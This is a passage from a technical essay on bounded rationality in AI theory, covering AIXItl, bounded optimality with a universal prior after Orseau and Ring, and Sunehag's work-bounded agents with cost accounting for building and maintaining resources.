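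The reply is partly convincing. Finding a bounded-optimal program also becomes a purely computational problem, but only after somebody has specified the environments and their probabilities, which Hutter's construction doesn't require. However, the remaining computational problem, finding a good program without trying them all, is close to the original problem.

In 1995, before AIXItl existed, Russell and Subramanian doubted this approach. They suspected, without proof, that simple designs that are right in principle may be poor starting points for designs that work within real limits. Later work on AIXI gives their suspicion some support, since MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play simple games only after its designers dropped both the enumeration of programs and the proofs.

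Hutter was more worried that evolution, with its enormous computing power, might have stored something like the number Ω in human genes, and that human reasoning might rely on it. The first n binary digits of Ω would be enough to work out which programs of up to n bits ever stop, but no algorithm can compute these digits in general. If evolution did store something like this, it would have done the search over billions of years, and a short, general algorithm would be too slow to reach human intelligence by itself. Its designers would have to copy the missing part from genes or brains.

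Hutter also allows the designer to put useful knowledge, including special-purpose algorithms, into AIXItl's first percept, but says it would be cheating to claim afterwards that the agent had no built-in knowledge. He concludes that there is no sharp line between building such an agent and training it. In practice, then, AIXItl's designer might have to supply much more than the three limits and a system of logic.

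### A universal prior for a finite machine

Orseau and Ring note that bounded optimality can easily be extended to use Solomonoff's universal prior. The designer replaces the probability of each environment in V(p, M, **E**) with its weight in Hutter's mixture ξ, and so doesn't have to list the expected problems. The resulting definition has AIXItl's generality and, like bounded optimality, penalizes slow programs for their null actions.

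However, the designer can no longer be sure of completing the search. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the designer has simulated environments with a total weight of 0.9. If program A leads program B by 0.15 so far, A is better, because the remaining environments can change the difference by at most 0.1. If A leads by only 0.05, the designer has to continue. Because no general procedure can identify all the environment programs that will never produce another percept, the unresolved weight may stay above 0.05 forever.

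The extension also changes what utility can depend on. In the 1995 model, the utility function scores states of the world, such as letters in the correct bins. The programs in a universal prior have no common set of states, so the score has to depend on something they all produce, and Orseau and Ring use the history of actions and percepts. A sorter that never finds out which bin was correct could then not be scored directly on accuracy.

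A universal prior may also be a poor choice for a small machine. An environment with a 100-bit description has 2^900 times the weight of one that needs 1,000 bits. If there isn't enough memory to handle both well, the best program will use almost all of it for the simpler environment, even if the designer only cares about the more complex one, such as sorting post. AIXI doesn't face this conflict because its computing power is unlimited.

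A description's length also depends on the programming language, and a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Orseau and Ring would adjust the prior for human knowledge, or even replace it with an accurate model of the real world, though they consider it unrealistic to expect one. Either change means the designer again has to decide which problems to expect, so the extension answers Das's first question only for designers who know nothing about where their agent will work.

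### Counting the search as work

Sunehag counts the search itself as work. He says AIXI leaves out the work saved by reusing the result of a computation. One of his examples is a machine that receives a string one bit at a time and reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If it starts again from the first bit each time, 100 reports take 5,150 units of work. If it keeps the previous answer and its place in the string, they take 200.

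A work-bounded agent, in Sunehag's sense, is a fixed system whose retained state changes over time. The state can hold programs, learned parameters, data and unfinished calculations. The agent's work includes reading observations, choosing which computations to perform, using or storing their results, and updating its beliefs. Choosing a computation therefore counts toward the same limit as performing it.

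Information can replace work. Suppose an agent has to find a particular 20-bit string by testing candidates one at a time. Without help, it may need 1,048,576 tests. If somebody supplies the first 10 bits, it needs at most 1,024. Sunehag defines the work-bounded complexity of a task as the length of the shortest extra input with which the agent can complete it within a given budget. With a budget of 1,000 tests, this agent needs 11 bits in the worst case. In the RSA example, 1,024 bits from the designer replace the entire search for the prime.

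Sunehag treats obtaining a useful state as a task that itself takes work. A table of solved chess endgames, for example, takes a lot of work to build but very little to consult. He also describes a search for a reusable routine, which tries every routine up to a certain length on a fixed set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work, including checking answers. Some routines would run forever, so the search alternates the steps of each one with those of an exhaustive procedure that is certain to finish. The search can also choose to use no routine, so its choice never needs more total work on the training tasks than the exhaustive procedure alone.

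Like AIXItl's search, this one covers every short program. But it runs once instead of every turn, it needs no proofs about future reward, and Sunehag counts the computation it uses. It gives no guarantee about tasks outside the training set, so the designer still has to decide which problems to expect.

To decide whether a resource is worth building, Sunehag compares complete plans over a fixed number of future tasks, H. Every plan must reach the required performance using only the information and storage available at the time. Its cost has four parts:

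cost of a plan = (information supplied, work spent acquiring resources, work spent on tasks and upkeep, storage used)

One plan is clearly cheaper than another if it is no more expensive in any part and less expensive in at least one. Otherwise, somebody has to choose weights that put the four parts on a common scale. If a resource costs C to acquire, saves Δ per task and costs κ per task to keep, all in weighted units, it pays for itself when

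H × (Δ − κ) > C

A resource that takes 1,000 units to build, saves 5 per task and uses 1 per task for upkeep is worth having if the agent will face more than 250 tasks. But suppose the resource becomes useful less and less often, saving one unit at tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing in between. After a million tasks it has saved only 20 units, so even a very small upkeep per task will eventually exceed the savings.

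Maintenance works similarly. If a resource has a 2% chance of being lost before each task and takes 500 units to restore, restoring it takes 10 units per task on average. Preventing the loss is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 10 units per task.

This method can include both the designer's search and the agent's search in one account. Factoring the RSA key counts as acquisition work, which a plan must make up for by decoding messages faster. Sunehag also proposes counting human and machine work separately, because AI agents that write code and run tests can save researchers' time while total computation rises.

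The accounting still has to start at some point. Whatever the agent already has then is treated as given, except for the length of its description and the storage it uses. If a designer factored the key the day before, that work isn't counted. Sunehag notes that counting the production of earlier resources means extending the history back to include it, but the longer history also has a starting point.

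The comparison includes the work an agent does to decide what to build, but it doesn't find the best plan. Somebody has to think of the plans first, and searching through all feasible plans could be as hard as searching for a bounded-optimal program. Bounded optimality also maximizes the score on a given machine, whereas Sunehag sets a required level of performance and minimizes the cost.

Finally, work and delay are different quantities. A late answer makes a plan worse only if the performance requirements include a deadline or the rule for future tasks depends on timing. In the three-rule example, running r2 and then r3 takes the same work as running r3 and then r2, but with the uncertain deadline the first order is worth 0.25 and the second 0.21.
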